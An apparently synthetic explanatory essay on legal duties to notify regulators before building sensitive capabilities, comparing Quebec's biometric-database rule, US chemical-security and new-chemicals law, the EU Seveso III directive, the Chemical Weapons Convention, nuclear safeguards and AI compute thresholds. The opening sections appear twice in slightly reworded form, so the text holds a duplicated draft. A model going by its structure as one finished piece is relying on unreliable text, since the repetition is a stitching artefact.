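# Duties to notify a regulator before building a sensitive capability

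## What a duty to notify before building is

A notification duty legally requires a person, company or state to tell an authority about a planned or new capability that is dangerous or intrusive. The builder may not need the authority's consent. Governments have applied such duties to chemical plants and nuclear facilities for decades, and to large AI models since 2023. A notice is most useful when it arrives early enough for someone to read it and for the builder to change course, and the laws differ in how well they ensure this.

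A shop in Quebec that wants cameras at its doors to recognise people it has caught stealing before first needs a biometric database, a stored collection of bodily measurements, such as face or fingerprint templates, used to recognise people. Section 45 of the province's information-technology law requires the shop to disclose the database to the privacy regulator promptly, and at least 60 days before putting it into service. The regulator can dictate how the shop makes and uses the database, suspend or prohibit its entry into service, or order its destruction (Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec, 2025, which reproduces the section in a decision on a database planned by the grocery chain Metro). It can also do nothing, and section 45 does not make the shop wait past the sixtieth day for an answer. The commission warns in its guide for organisations, *Biométrie* (2022), that its acknowledgement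 of a disclosure is in no way an approval.

### Notices, registers, licences and incident reports

A duty to notify resembles licensing and registration, but they differ in who has to act and what happens if the authority doesn't respond. Under a notification duty, the builder has to notify the authority, and can normally go ahead if it hasn't responded by the end of any waiting period. Under a licensing law, the authority has to act too, and the builder can't start until it grants a license. Registration puts the builder's details on an official list. The authority's role is then mostly clerical, and its failure to respond matters only if the law requires the builder to be on the list before starting.

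Incident reporting differs because it begins after something has gone wrong. *Changes to Quebec's Private Sector Privacy Legislation* (2023), by the law firm DWW, sets out separate duties for a Quebec organisation that suffers a "confidentiality incident". By then the data exist and the harm may have happened, so no project is waiting for the regulator's reply.

Some proposals combine these forms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes a 2024 US bill that would have asked developers of smaller AI models to pre-register and run benchmark tests, while developers of larger models would have needed a permit before training or deployment. Four US senators proposed a framework with notice of development, then evaluation, then a licence before release.

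A law's name is an unreliable guide to which form the law takes. DWW lists Quebec's 60-day duty under the heading "Biometric Database Registration". The US Toxic Substances Control Act is more misleading. It calls its document a notice, but the default outcome, meaning what the law says happens if the authority does not respond in time, is close to that of a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains that a company must file at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new substance. The EPA must then review the notice, choose one of five determinations about the likelihood of unreasonable risk, and take whatever action that determination requires. Before Congress amended the act in 2016, a company could start once the review period had expired, but now it has to wait for the determination,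 even if it comes late.

### The five steps

All these regimes follow the same sequence of a trigger, a notice, a standstill period, a review and a power to object, though some omit a step.

The trigger is the fact that makes the duty apply, such as a quantity held, a kind of data collected or an amount of computation used. When the trigger is a number, the law sets a threshold. The number is usually a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger the law addresses. Under the eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, the US rules on securing chemical plants against terrorists, a plant had to file if it possessed a listed chemical at or above a set quantity. The quantity was a proxy for what an attacker could do with the chemical. For AI models the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point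 operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* favours this proxy partly because a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can verify it afterwards. The article also notes that training compute misses some dangers, since a small model trained on biological or chemical data can be hazardous with far less compute.

A notice under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, covers the substances, their quantity and physical form, the planned activity, and anything in the surroundings that could cause an accident or make one worse. EPA asks for chemical identity, use and exposure, but only as far as the company knows them or can reasonably find them out. Lead time is the time between the notice and the step it warns of, and it is negative when the notice comes after that step. For example, the US chemical-security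 form, called a Top-Screen, was due within 60 days after a plant came to possess the chemicals, according to the eCFR's *Submissions schedule*. The same rules defined a chemical facility to include one that "plans to possess" a dangerous quantity. Officials could ask such a facility for information at any time, but only possession triggered the automatic duty to file.

The builder may not go ahead during the standstill period, which lasts 60 days in Quebec. Seveso III sets no fixed period, but for sites holding the larger listed quantities, the authority must send the operator its conclusions on a safety report before construction or operation begins. Lower-tier sites must notify the authority but don't have to submit a safety report, so the directive doesn't require the authority to send them conclusions. The US chemical-security rules had no standstill because the plant already held the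 chemicals.

Review may be mandatory or optional. EPA must examine every new-chemical notice, while Quebec's commission may take no action on a declaration, write back about problems, or use its formal powers. A regulator's formal powers are the last step, and they vary more between regimes than any other step. The steps in eight regimes are as follows.

| Regime | Trigger | Notice due | Power to object | Only after the capability exists? |
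|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec biometrics (section 45) | Creating a biometric database | At least 60 days before service | Suspend or prohibit service; order destruction | No, though the database may exist unused |
| US chemical security (lapsed 2023) | Possessing a listed chemical at or above its threshold | Within 60 days after possession begins | No prior veto; penalties and orders to cease operations | Yes |
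| EU Seveso rules | Actual or anticipated presence of listed quantities | For new sites, a "reasonable period" before construction or operation | Prohibit use if safety measures are seriously deficient (Article 19) | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A state's plan to run a small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals | At least 180 days before operations begin | No veto over a permitted facility; inspection | No |
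| US new-chemicals law (section 5) | Making or importing a new substance, or a significant new use | At least 90 days before | Restrict or prohibit; no start without a determination | No |
| Nuclear safeguards (modified Code 3.1) | A decision to build a nuclear facility | As soon as the state decides on or authorises construction | No veto; inspection and referral to the UN Security Council | No |
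| EU AI Act (Articles 51, 52 and 93) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it | No veto over training; restriction or recall from the market | It can be |
| US compute reports (revoked 2025) | Training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | On an ongoing basis, with no fixed date before training | None | No |

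The Chemical Weapons Convention row shows only the treaty's strictest notice requirement, and other declarations have different deadlines. Schedule 1 is the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, including nerve agents. The nuclear row follows the current version of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard reporting code. In both cases the builder is a state, and the international body can inspect and report but cannot refuse a permitted project.

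Only the US chemical-security programme required notice solely after the capability existed, and it has stopped running. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, records that the programme's authorisation lapsed in July 2023 and that high-risk plants now identify and manage their own security risks. Under the EU AI Act, the timing of notice depends on when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, because the two-week notice period starts then. A developer planning a very large training run knows this early, but one who learns it only when the model crosses the threshold can lawfully notify after the model has gained much of its ability.

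### Why legislators choose notice over a licence

The plainest reason to require notice rather than a license is cost. A government can collect a little information from many builders and then closely supervise only a few. Anderson (2019) reports in *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)* that 36,811 facilities had filed the US chemical-security form by January 2015. In May 2018, 2,466 high-risk facilities had an approved security plan. About one filer in fifteen ended up under close supervision, though this ratio is rough because the figures come from different dates. A licensing law with the same trigger would have required a decision on every filer.

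Notice is also quicker for the builder, and here the same programme shows the price. In 2013 GAO estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 security plans then in their queue. Had those plants needed approval before operating, they would have stood idle, or officials would have waved them through. As it was, they carried on working under plans that nobody had yet approved. (The department reported in 2016 that it had cleared the backlog.)

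An authority may also know too little about a new technology's risks to set a fair standard for refusing a licence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly during the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after earlier models had scored close to zero. If developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do, a legislature can hardly specify which models to forbid. The article therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny. That seems right, but the approach then depends entirely on how good the scrutiny is.

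Critics of notification duties have long objected that notice without review is just paperwork, since the authority can file the form while the project goes ahead as planned. Quebec's rules allow this. Éducaloi's *Biometrics*, a guide from a legal-education organisation, reports that more than 120 businesses and public bodies there told the commission in a single year that they collect biometrics. The law does not guarantee any of them more than a receipt. Notices can also be inaccurate. Anderson describes a sample check from which GAO estimated that about 4,200 US plants with toxic chemicals (95 percent confidence interval 2,798 to 5,822) had misreported how far a poisonous cloud could spread. Officials were using these distances, unverified, to rank the danger.

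The objection is strong, but a notice that nobody answers can still be useful later. Under Seveso III, authorities use notifications to find neighbouring plants where one accident could set off another, which no single operator could work out alone. The duty may also change projects before anyone files a notice. Quebec's guide tells organisations to test first whether they need biometrics, and to modify or abandon a project that fails the test instead of declaring it. Some organisations may have dropped databases at this stage, but nobody can count those cases, so I would be wary of relying on them.

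## What a duty to notify before building is

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell an authority about a planned or new capability that is dangerous or intrusive. The duty may fall on a person, a company or a state, and the builder does not necessarily need the authority's consent. Governments have applied such duties to chemical plants and nuclear facilities for decades, and to large AI models since 2023. A notice is most useful when it arrives early enough for someone to read it while the builder can still change its plans, and the laws differ in how well they ensure this.

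A shop in Quebec that wants its door cameras to recognise people it has caught stealing first needs a biometric database, which is a stored collection of bodily measurements, such as face or fingerprint templates, used to recognise people. Section 45 of the province's information-technology law requires the shop to disclose the database to the privacy regulator promptly, and at least 60 days before putting it into service. The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2025), which reproduced the section in its decision on a database planned by the grocery chain Metro, can dictate how the shop makes and uses the database, suspend or prohibit its entry into service, order its destruction, or do nothing. The commission warns in its guide for organisations, *Biométrie* (2022), that its acknowledgement of a disclosure is in no way an approval, but section 45 does not make the shop wait past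 the sixtieth day for an answer.

### Notices, registers, licences and incident reports

A duty to notify differs from similar legal duties in who has to act and what happens if the authority does not respond. Under a notification duty, the builder has to inform the authority and can normally go ahead if it hears nothing by the end of any waiting period. Under a licensing law, the authority has to act too, and the builder cannot start until it grants a licence. Registration puts the builder's particulars on an official list. The authority's part is mostly clerical, and its failure to respond matters only where the law requires the builder to be on the list before starting.

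Incident reporting applies after something has gone wrong. *Changes to Quebec’s Private Sector Privacy Legislation* (2023), by the law firm DWW, sets out separate duties for a Quebec organisation that suffers a "confidentiality incident". By then the data exist and the harm may have happened, so no project is waiting for the regulator's reply.

Some proposals combine these forms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes a 2024 US bill that would have asked developers of smaller AI models to pre-register and run benchmark tests, and required developers of larger ones to get a permit before training or deployment. Four US senators proposed a framework with notice of development, model evaluation and a licence before deployment.

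Names are an unreliable guide to which form a law takes. DWW files Quebec's 60-day duty under the heading "Biometric Database Registration". The US Toxic Substances Control Act calls its document a notice, but its default outcome (what happens if the authority does not respond in time) is close to that of a licence. As the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) document *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains, a company must file at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new substance. EPA must then review the notice, make one of five determinations about the likelihood of unreasonable risk, and take whatever action that determination requires. Before Congress amended the act in 2016, a company could start once the review period had expired, but now it must wait for the determination, even if EPA misses the deadline.

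### The five steps

All these regimes follow the same sequence of a trigger, a notice, a standstill period, a review and a power to object, though some omit a step.

The trigger is the fact that makes the duty apply, such as a quantity held, a kind of data collected or an amount of computation used. If the trigger is a number, the law sets a threshold at which the duty takes effect. The number is usually a proxy for the danger, chosen because it is easy to measure. Under the eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, the US rules on securing chemical plants against terrorists, a plant had to file if it possessed a listed chemical at or above a set quantity. The quantity was a proxy for what an attacker could do with the chemical. For AI models the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).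 *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* favours training compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can verify it afterwards. The article also acknowledges that this measure misses some dangers, since a small model trained on biological or chemical data can be hazardous at a fraction of the compute.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III after the site of an Italian chemical accident, requires the notice to give the substances, their quantity and physical form, the planned activity, and anything in the surroundings that could cause an accident or make one worse. EPA asks for chemical identity, use and exposure, but only as far as the company knows these things or can reasonably find them out. The lead time is the time between the notice and the step it warns of, and it is negative when the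 notice comes after that step. For example, the US chemical-security form, called a Top-Screen, was due within 60 days after a plant came into possession of the chemicals, according to the eCFR's *Submissions schedule*. The same rules defined a chemical facility to include one that "plans to possess" a dangerous quantity, and officials could ask such a facility for information at any time, but the automatic duty to file applied only to facilities that already possessed the chemicals.

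During the standstill period, the builder may not go ahead. Quebec's lasts 60 days. Seveso III sets no number of days, but for sites holding the larger listed quantities, the authority must send the operator its conclusions on the safety report before construction or operation begins. Lower-tier sites must notify the authority but don't have to submit a safety report, so the directive doesn't require the authority to send them such conclusions. The US chemical-security rules had no standstill because the plant already held the chemicals.

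A regulator may be required to review a notice or free to decide whether to. EPA must examine every new-chemical notice, while Quebec's commission may take no action on a declaration, write back about problems, or use its formal powers. The last step is the regulator's use of any powers it has, which vary by regime from the power to impose a ban to none at all. The steps in eight regimes are as follows.

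| Regime | Trigger | Notice due | Power to object | Only after the capability exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec biometrics (section 45) | Creating a biometric database | At least 60 days before service | Suspend or prohibit service; order destruction | No, though the database may exist unused |
| US chemical security (lapsed 2023) | Possessing a listed chemical at or above its threshold | Within 60 days after possession begins | No prior veto; penalties and orders to cease operations | Yes |
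| EU Seveso rules | Actual or anticipated presence of listed quantities | For new sites, a "reasonable period" before construction or operation | Prohibit use if safety measures are seriously deficient (Article 19) | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A state's plan to run a small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals | At least 180 days before operations begin | No veto over a permitted facility; inspection | No |
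| US new-chemicals law (section 5) | Making or importing a new substance, or a significant new use | At least 90 days before | Restrict or prohibit; no start without a determination | No |
| Nuclear safeguards (modified Code 3.1) | A decision to build a nuclear facility | As soon as the state decides on or authorises construction | No veto; inspection and referral to the UN Security Council | No |
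| EU AI Act (Articles 51, 52 and 93) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it | No veto over training; restriction or recall from the market | It can be |
| US compute reports (revoked 2025) | Training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | On an ongoing basis, with no fixed date before training | None | No |

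The Chemical Weapons Convention row shows only the treaty's strictest notice requirement, and other declarations have different deadlines. Schedule 1 is the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, including nerve agents. The nuclear row follows the current version of the reporting code that the International Atomic Energy Agency and states agree on. In both cases a state must give the notice, and the international body can inspect and report but cannot refuse a permitted project.

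The US chemical-security programme was the only one that required notice solely after the capability existed, and it has stopped running. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, records that the programme's authorisation lapsed in July 2023 and that high-risk plants now identify and manage their own security risks. The EU AI Act is harder to classify because its two-week notice period starts when the developer learns that a model will cross the threshold or has crossed it. A developer planning a very large training run knows this early on, but one who learns of it only on crossing can lawfully notify when much of the model's ability already exists.

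### Why legislators choose notice over a licence

The plainest reason to require notice rather than a license is cost. A government can collect a little information from many builders and then closely supervise only a few. Anderson (2019), in *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)*, counted 36,811 facilities that had filed the US chemical-security form by January 2015. In May 2018, 2,466 high-risk facilities had an approved security plan. The dates differ, so the ratio is rough, but about one filer in fifteen ended up under close supervision. A licensing law with the same trigger would have required a decision on every filer.

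Notice is also quicker for the builder, and here the same programme shows the price. In 2013 GAO estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 security plans then in their queue. Had those plants needed approval before operating, they would have stood idle, or officials would have waved them through. As it was, they carried on working under plans that nobody had yet approved. (The department reported in 2016 that it had cleared the backlog.)

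An authority may also know too little about the risks of a new technology to set a fair standard for refusing a licence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly during the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after earlier models had scored close to zero. If developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do, a legislature can hardly specify which models to forbid. The article therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny. That seems right, but the approach then depends entirely on the quality of that scrutiny.

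This is why a standing objection to notice without review is that it is just paperwork. The builder submits a form, the authority files it, and the project goes ahead as planned. Quebec's rules allow this. More than 120 businesses and public bodies there told the commission in a single year that they collect biometrics, according to Éducaloi's *Biometrics*, a plain-language legal guide, and none was guaranteed any response beyond a receipt. Notices can also be inaccurate. Anderson describes a sample check from which GAO estimated that about 4,200 US plants with toxic chemicals (95 percent confidence interval 2,798 to 5,822) had misreported how far a poisonous cloud could spread. Officials were using those distances, unverified, to rank the danger.

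A notice that nobody answers can still be useful, although the objection is strong. Under Seveso III, authorities use notifications to find neighbouring plants where an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or worse, which a single operator could hardly work out alone. The duty may also change projects before any notice arrives. Quebec's guide tells organisations to test first whether they need biometrics at all, and to modify or drop a project that fails the test. This second defence of notification is plausible but very hard to check, because nobody can count the databases that organisations abandoned at that stage.

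### Four measures of meaningful review

What an authority does with the notices it receives is easier to observe, and four measures capture most of it.

The share of notices examined is the number that an official assessed on substance, divided by the number received. An automatic receipt does not count as an assessment. The measure leaves out non-filers, meaning builders who were obliged to notify and did not, so an authority could examine every notice it received and still miss them. Anderson writes that when US officials compared their chemical-security filings with other federal and state records, they found about 1,000 additional facilities that should have reported.

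Time to decision is meaningful only when compared with the standstill period. If the number of days from notice to decision, divided by the number of days of standstill, is above one, the builder could lawfully have started before the authority decided, unless the builder had agreed to wait. Under the US new-chemicals law, a company cannot start until the agency decides, so the same ratio measures how long the agency kept the company waiting. Where a law has no standstill, the only useful comparison is with the builder's own schedule.

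The share of projects that builders changed or stopped after giving notice comes closest to answering the main question, but it is also the easiest measure to misread. A low share may mean that the authority is weak or that builders prepared well. Counting only formal orders also misses some changes. By April 2015 US officials had inspected 83 chemical facilities with approved security plans and found nearly half of them not fully compliant, yet they had issued no penalties because they thought it more productive to work with the plants. By May 2018 they had carried out 3,553 inspections, which led to corrective actions against two facilities. Counting only those two would suggest that inspections achieved almost nothing, so the count has to include projects that builders altered after a letter or telephone call, where records exist.

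The last test is whether the authority acted before the builder had built the thing, which depends on what counts as built. In 2020, before Quebec adopted its 60-day rule, a company declared that it had created a biometric database on 1 September and would put it into service on the 23rd, according to a decision of the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec. An order between those dates would have come too late to prevent the collection but in time to prevent the use. Similarly, an authority that objects to a chemical plant after construction but before operation can no longer move the site, though it can still keep the tanks empty. For an AI model, "built" could refer to the start of training, the end of training or release. The US chemical-security programme could not have passed this test for possession, because the chemicals were already on site by the time a Top-Screen fell due.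 Officials could then influence only the fence around them and who had access.

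## Triggers set by quantity: hazardous chemicals

For a quantity of chemicals to trigger a legal duty, a government needs a list of substances, a threshold for each, and rules for counting what a site holds. The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the EU's Seveso III directive and the Chemical Weapons Convention have all three, but their thresholds for the same substance can differ by a factor of a thousand. CFATS was written to guard against terrorism, Seveso III against industrial accidents, and the convention against chemical warfare.

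### The US list of chemicals of interest

The CFATS list contains 322 "chemicals of interest", each with at least one threshold, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015). Plants that reached a threshold had to file a Top-Screen, an online questionnaire about the site's location, its chemicals and their quantities. Officials used the answers to decide whether to regulate a plant further, so reaching a threshold did not in itself make the plant high-risk in law. They released 80 percent of filers at that first stage.

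The Department of Homeland Security's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) sets separate thresholds for three kinds of attack: releasing a chemical on site, stealing it for use elsewhere, and sabotaging a shipment so that it gives off poisonous gas on contact with water.

| Danger | Usual threshold | What the plant counts |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a toxic chemical | 500 to 20,000 pounds | Stock across the whole site, including tanks, pipes and parked rail cars |
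| Release of a flammable chemical | 10,000 pounds | The same |
| Detonation of explosives on site | 5,000 pounds | The same |
| Theft of chemical weapons or their ingredients | 100 grams to 220 pounds | Only stock in transport packaging, such as cylinders, drums and tank cars |
| Theft of poisonous gases | 15 to 500 pounds | The same |
| Theft of explosives or bomb ingredients | 100 to 400 pounds | The same |
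| Sabotage of a shipment | Any shipment that must carry a hazard placard | Chemicals the plant ships |

Sulphur dioxide had two thresholds, 5,000 pounds for release and 500 pounds for theft. A plant with 4,000 pounds in a fixed tank did not have to file the form, but a plant with 500 pounds in cylinders did. A tank car connected to the plant for unloading counted towards both totals, because an attacker could release its contents or steal it.

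Some of the figures have a physical basis. The 400-pound threshold for most bomb ingredients is roughly what a small car bomb requires. The 15-pound threshold for the most poisonous gases equals about three of the smallest standard commercial packages. For toxic releases, the department adopted the thresholds in the Environmental Protection Agency's accident-prevention rules. It first proposed thresholds a quarter lower, because a deliberate attack could be worse than an accident, but it kept the agency's figures and changed how plants count their chemicals. The agency counts each industrial process separately, assuming that an accident would empty the largest vessel, whereas the department counted the whole site's total because an attacker could open several vessels. A plant with three separate processes, each holding 4,000 pounds of sulphur dioxide, would therefore be below the threshold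 under the agency's rules but well above it under the department's.

The department based other thresholds more on how many people would have had to file. Almost 4,000 of the about 4,300 comments on its draft list concerned propane. Farmers, campsites and bakeries objected to a proposed threshold of 7,500 pounds. The department raised it to 60,000 pounds, its estimate of the most that a non-industrial customer typically uses, and let plants leave tanks of 10,000 pounds or less out of their count. For theft of chlorine, the general method gave a threshold of 45 pounds, but the department chose 500, partly because the lower figure would have burdened many manufacturers and been difficult to enforce. One commenter had asked for 150 pounds, the size of a common cylinder, for fear that terrorists would use stolen chlorine against public gatherings.

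The department's reasoning on ammonium nitrate fertiliser is weaker. It set the theft threshold at 2,000 pounds, five times the usual figure for bomb ingredients, to cover manufacturers and distributors but not individual farmers. It argued that terrorists want to kill as many people as possible and so have less interest in attacking rural sites. That argument doesn't apply to theft, because a thief would take the fertiliser somewhere else. The Oklahoma City bomber killed 168 people in 1995 with ammonium nitrate fertiliser mixed with fuel oil, according to the GAO report. The higher threshold may still have been a sensible concession to farming, but the danger of theft doesn't justify it.

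### The lapse of the US programme

The programme lapsed in July 2023 even though the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the recess. Supporters later tried to revive it through an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the trade publication 3E. Congress had not restored the programme by September 2026, when GAO described it as discontinued.

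The lapse ended the duty to file, so the government could no longer track where the chemicals were. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that ran the programme, estimated that at least 200 new facilities acquired listed chemicals in the first four months, Chemistry World reported, but it no longer had the filings to confirm this. CISA also told GAO that it could not collect the information needed to identify high-risk plants. When GAO asked for the data from before the lapse, CISA no longer kept them in a readily accessible form.

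Renewing the law would not by itself rebuild the programme. The number of active CISA staff directly supporting its work on the chemical sector fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. CISA still offers plants voluntary help through ChemLock, although it has cut back on site assessments. Plants do not have to tell the agency that they exist.

### Tiers and the sum rule in Seveso III

The European Union's Seveso III directive gives most substances two thresholds. A site that reaches the first is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the second is upper-tier. For chlorine the thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes, and for petrol 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, has a single threshold of 150 kilograms, and any site that reaches it is upper-tier.

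Operators in both tiers must notify the authority before building or operating a site. They must also do so before modifying an existing site if the change alters its stock enough to bring it under the directive or move it between tiers. Both tiers must write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator's safety report must show that the operator took safety into account when designing and building the plant, and give the authority enough information to decide what others may build nearby.

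Under the directive, an operator must count the largest quantity that is present or likely to be present at any one time, including stock it expects to hold. It must also count dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control, as in the 1976 accident at Seveso, when a runaway reaction produced the dioxin that contaminated the town. In a draft set of answers about the directive, the European Commission (2016) explained that there is no exemption for a site that exceeds a threshold only for a short time.

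An operator could otherwise stay outside the directive by holding many dangerous substances, each just below its own threshold. The sum rule deals with this. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by that substance's threshold (Q) and adds up the results. The directive applies if

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1.

Suppose a site holds 30 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas, which has a lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes, and 3 tonnes of acetylene, which has a threshold of 5. Each is at 60 percent of its threshold, so neither alone would bring the site under the directive. But the fractions add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so the site is lower-tier. The operator then repeats the sum with the upper-tier thresholds, which are 200 and 50 tonnes. That gives 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21, so the site does not need a safety report.

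The operator calculates separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards, and the directive applies if any sum reaches 1. If the site replaced its acetylene with 180 kilograms of phosgene, a poisonous gas with a lower-tier threshold of 300 kilograms, the phosgene would also be at 60 percent. But phosgene would count toward the health sum and the petroleum gas toward the physical one, so neither sum would reach 1 and the directive would not apply. This is a gap in the rule, since a gas fire could burst the phosgene containers. Operators may ignore stocks of up to 2 percent of a threshold, but only if they keep them where they could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

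CFATS generally applied its thresholds to each chemical separately. A plant could hold 9,000 pounds each of five flammable gases, 45,000 pounds in all, without reaching the 10,000-pound threshold for any of them. The exception was chemical-warfare agents and their immediate precursors, for which the 100-gram threshold applied to the combined total.

The difference in purpose is clearest when the thresholds are side by side, all in tonnes.

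| Substance | CFATS | Seveso III, lower tier | Seveso III, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1.1 for release; 0.23 for theft | 10 | 25 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 4.5 for release | 50 | 200 |
| Propane | 27 for release | 50 | 200 |
| Ammonium nitrate fertiliser | 0.9 for theft | 1,250 | 5,000 |

The European threshold for fertiliser is more than a thousand times the American one because it is meant to prevent accidents, which endanger a neighbourhood only when a very large amount is stored. The American threshold is meant to prevent bomb-making, for which a van-load is enough.

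These thresholds bind operators only through national law, because the directive is addressed to the member states, which had until June 2015 to write it into their own rules. In November 2026 the European Commission decided to take Poland to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to adapt its rules to the directive, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión remite a Polonia al TJUE por incumplir la Directiva Seveso* (2026).

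### The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are as weapons and how useful they are for other purposes. According to the Department of Homeland Security's summary, Schedule 1 contains chemical-warfare agents and their immediate precursors, which have very few industrial or medical uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses. Schedule 3 chemicals have broad commercial uses, although armies once used some of them as weapons.

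The Convention's Verification Annex sets higher declaration thresholds for chemicals that pose less risk. A laboratory that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes must be declared unless its total is below 100 grams a year. For Schedule 2, a state must declare a site that makes, processes or consumes more than 1 kilogram a year of BZ, an incapacitating agent, more than 100 kilograms of the schedule's other toxic chemicals, or more than 1 tonne of its precursors. For Schedule 3, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year, and only production counts. States must declare activity they expect in the coming year as well as past activity.

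All these figures measure what passes through a site in a year, whereas CFATS and Seveso III measure what is there at one time. A site can therefore exceed one kind of threshold but not the other. Phosgene, for example, is a Schedule 3 chemical used to make plastics. A plant that makes 100 kilograms a day and uses it immediately produces more than 36 tonnes a year, so its government must declare the plant, but it may never hold the 300 kilograms that would bring it under Seveso III. A warehouse that stores 10 tonnes and makes none is an upper-tier Seveso site, but the Schedule 3 production threshold does not apply to it. Annual production is the better measure for a weapons treaty, since a state that wants an arsenal needs the capacity to make one, but the amount on site matters more to people living nearby.

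US officials borrowed the schedules for CFATS but set their own thresholds, at 2.2 pounds for Schedule 2 chemicals and 220 pounds for Schedule 3. They included only the chemicals in those two schedules that someone could turn into a weapon with simple equipment and techniques, so they dropped chloropicrin from their draft list.

### How well quantity works as a trigger

Quantity is useful as a trigger mainly because other people can check it. An inspector can read the gauge on a tank or compare delivery records with a published threshold, and the operator can make the same comparison beforehand. GAO did find misreported cloud distances in CFATS filings, but plants had to calculate those with a modelling tool. Quantity is also known early. Engineers decide the size of a tank before construction starts, so a law can apply to planned stock, as Seveso III does.

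The counting rules make it harder to check whether a plant has reached the threshold. Under CFATS, a plant did not count a rail car full of chlorine while the car was attached to the locomotive that had brought it, because the car was still in transit. The plant had to count the car once the crew uncoupled the locomotive. An inspector also sees the stock on only one day and has to rely on records for the rest of the year. Nor can regulators use a published threshold to find a plant that never files. West Fertilizer in Texas had not filed when its ammonium nitrate exploded in 2013.

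The most serious omission from a quantity threshold is location. Under CFATS, a depot with 59,000 pounds of propane beside a school did not have to file, while one with 61,000 pounds in a desert did. A regulator can account for location once a site files, since both the Top-Screen and the Seveso notification include it, but it learns nothing about the depot by the school. Anderson reports that in 2013 GAO found US officials still treating every plant as equally vulnerable to attack, regardless of location or security. They later revised the method.

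The legislator must choose a concentration below which a chemical in a mixture no longer counts towards the threshold. Under CFATS, 500 pounds of a mixture containing 5 percent acrolein, a toxic liquid, counted as 25 pounds of acrolein. Acrolein below 1 percent did not count at all, so a million pounds of a 0.9 percent mixture would have added nothing towards a threshold of 5,000 pounds, despite containing 9,000 pounds of acrolein. The cut-off is defensible because a dilute chemical is usually less dangerous, but commercial considerations can affect where it is set. The department first proposed to count hydrogen peroxide at concentrations of 30 percent or more, then raised the minimum to 35 percent, a common commercial grade, after several industries commented. It judged that the change would not significantly increase the chance of missing a high-risk plant.

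A list of names also goes out of date. Commenters warned the Department of Homeland Security in 2007 that plants would switch from listed chemicals to unlisted and possibly more dangerous ones. The department replied that it could revise the list, and could write to any plant and order it to complete a Top-Screen. GAO found in 2015 that the list had not changed since it was first published. This problem affects Seveso III less because only 48 of its entries are named substances or groups of substances. The rest are hazard categories, so a new chemical comes under the directive as soon as its classification puts it in one of them. Operators must assign waste and other unclassified materials to the most similar category. Under the Convention, states also declare sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals.

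Exemptions are different because legislators choose them knowingly. Seveso III leaves out military sites, pipelines and transport outside covered sites, offshore oil and gas, and most mining and landfill. CFATS left out public water and wastewater plants, sites belonging to the defence and energy departments, and sites under nuclear or maritime security rules. Some of these had another security regulator, which makes the exemption easier to justify. But water treatment uses chlorine, which is as poisonous at an exempt plant as at a covered one. Farms were never formally exempt from CFATS, but in January 2008 the Department of Homeland Security extended their 60-day filing deadline "until further notice", and Anderson described the extension as still in force in 2019.

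## Triggers set by kind of data and purpose: biometric databases

Quebec requires organisations to notify the regulator of a biometric database whatever its size, so the duty covers both a workshop that stores three employees' fingerprints and an airline that stores a million passengers' faces. The trigger is the kind of data an organisation holds or what it uses them for. People can disagree about these more easily than about a measured quantity, such as the amount of chlorine in a tank.

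Quebec's rules are in a 2001 information-technology law. BLG's *New Québec biometric requirements* (2022) describes Quebec as the first jurisdiction in Canada to introduce such a law. Sections 44 and 45 of the law each create a duty to notify the Commission d'accès à l'information.
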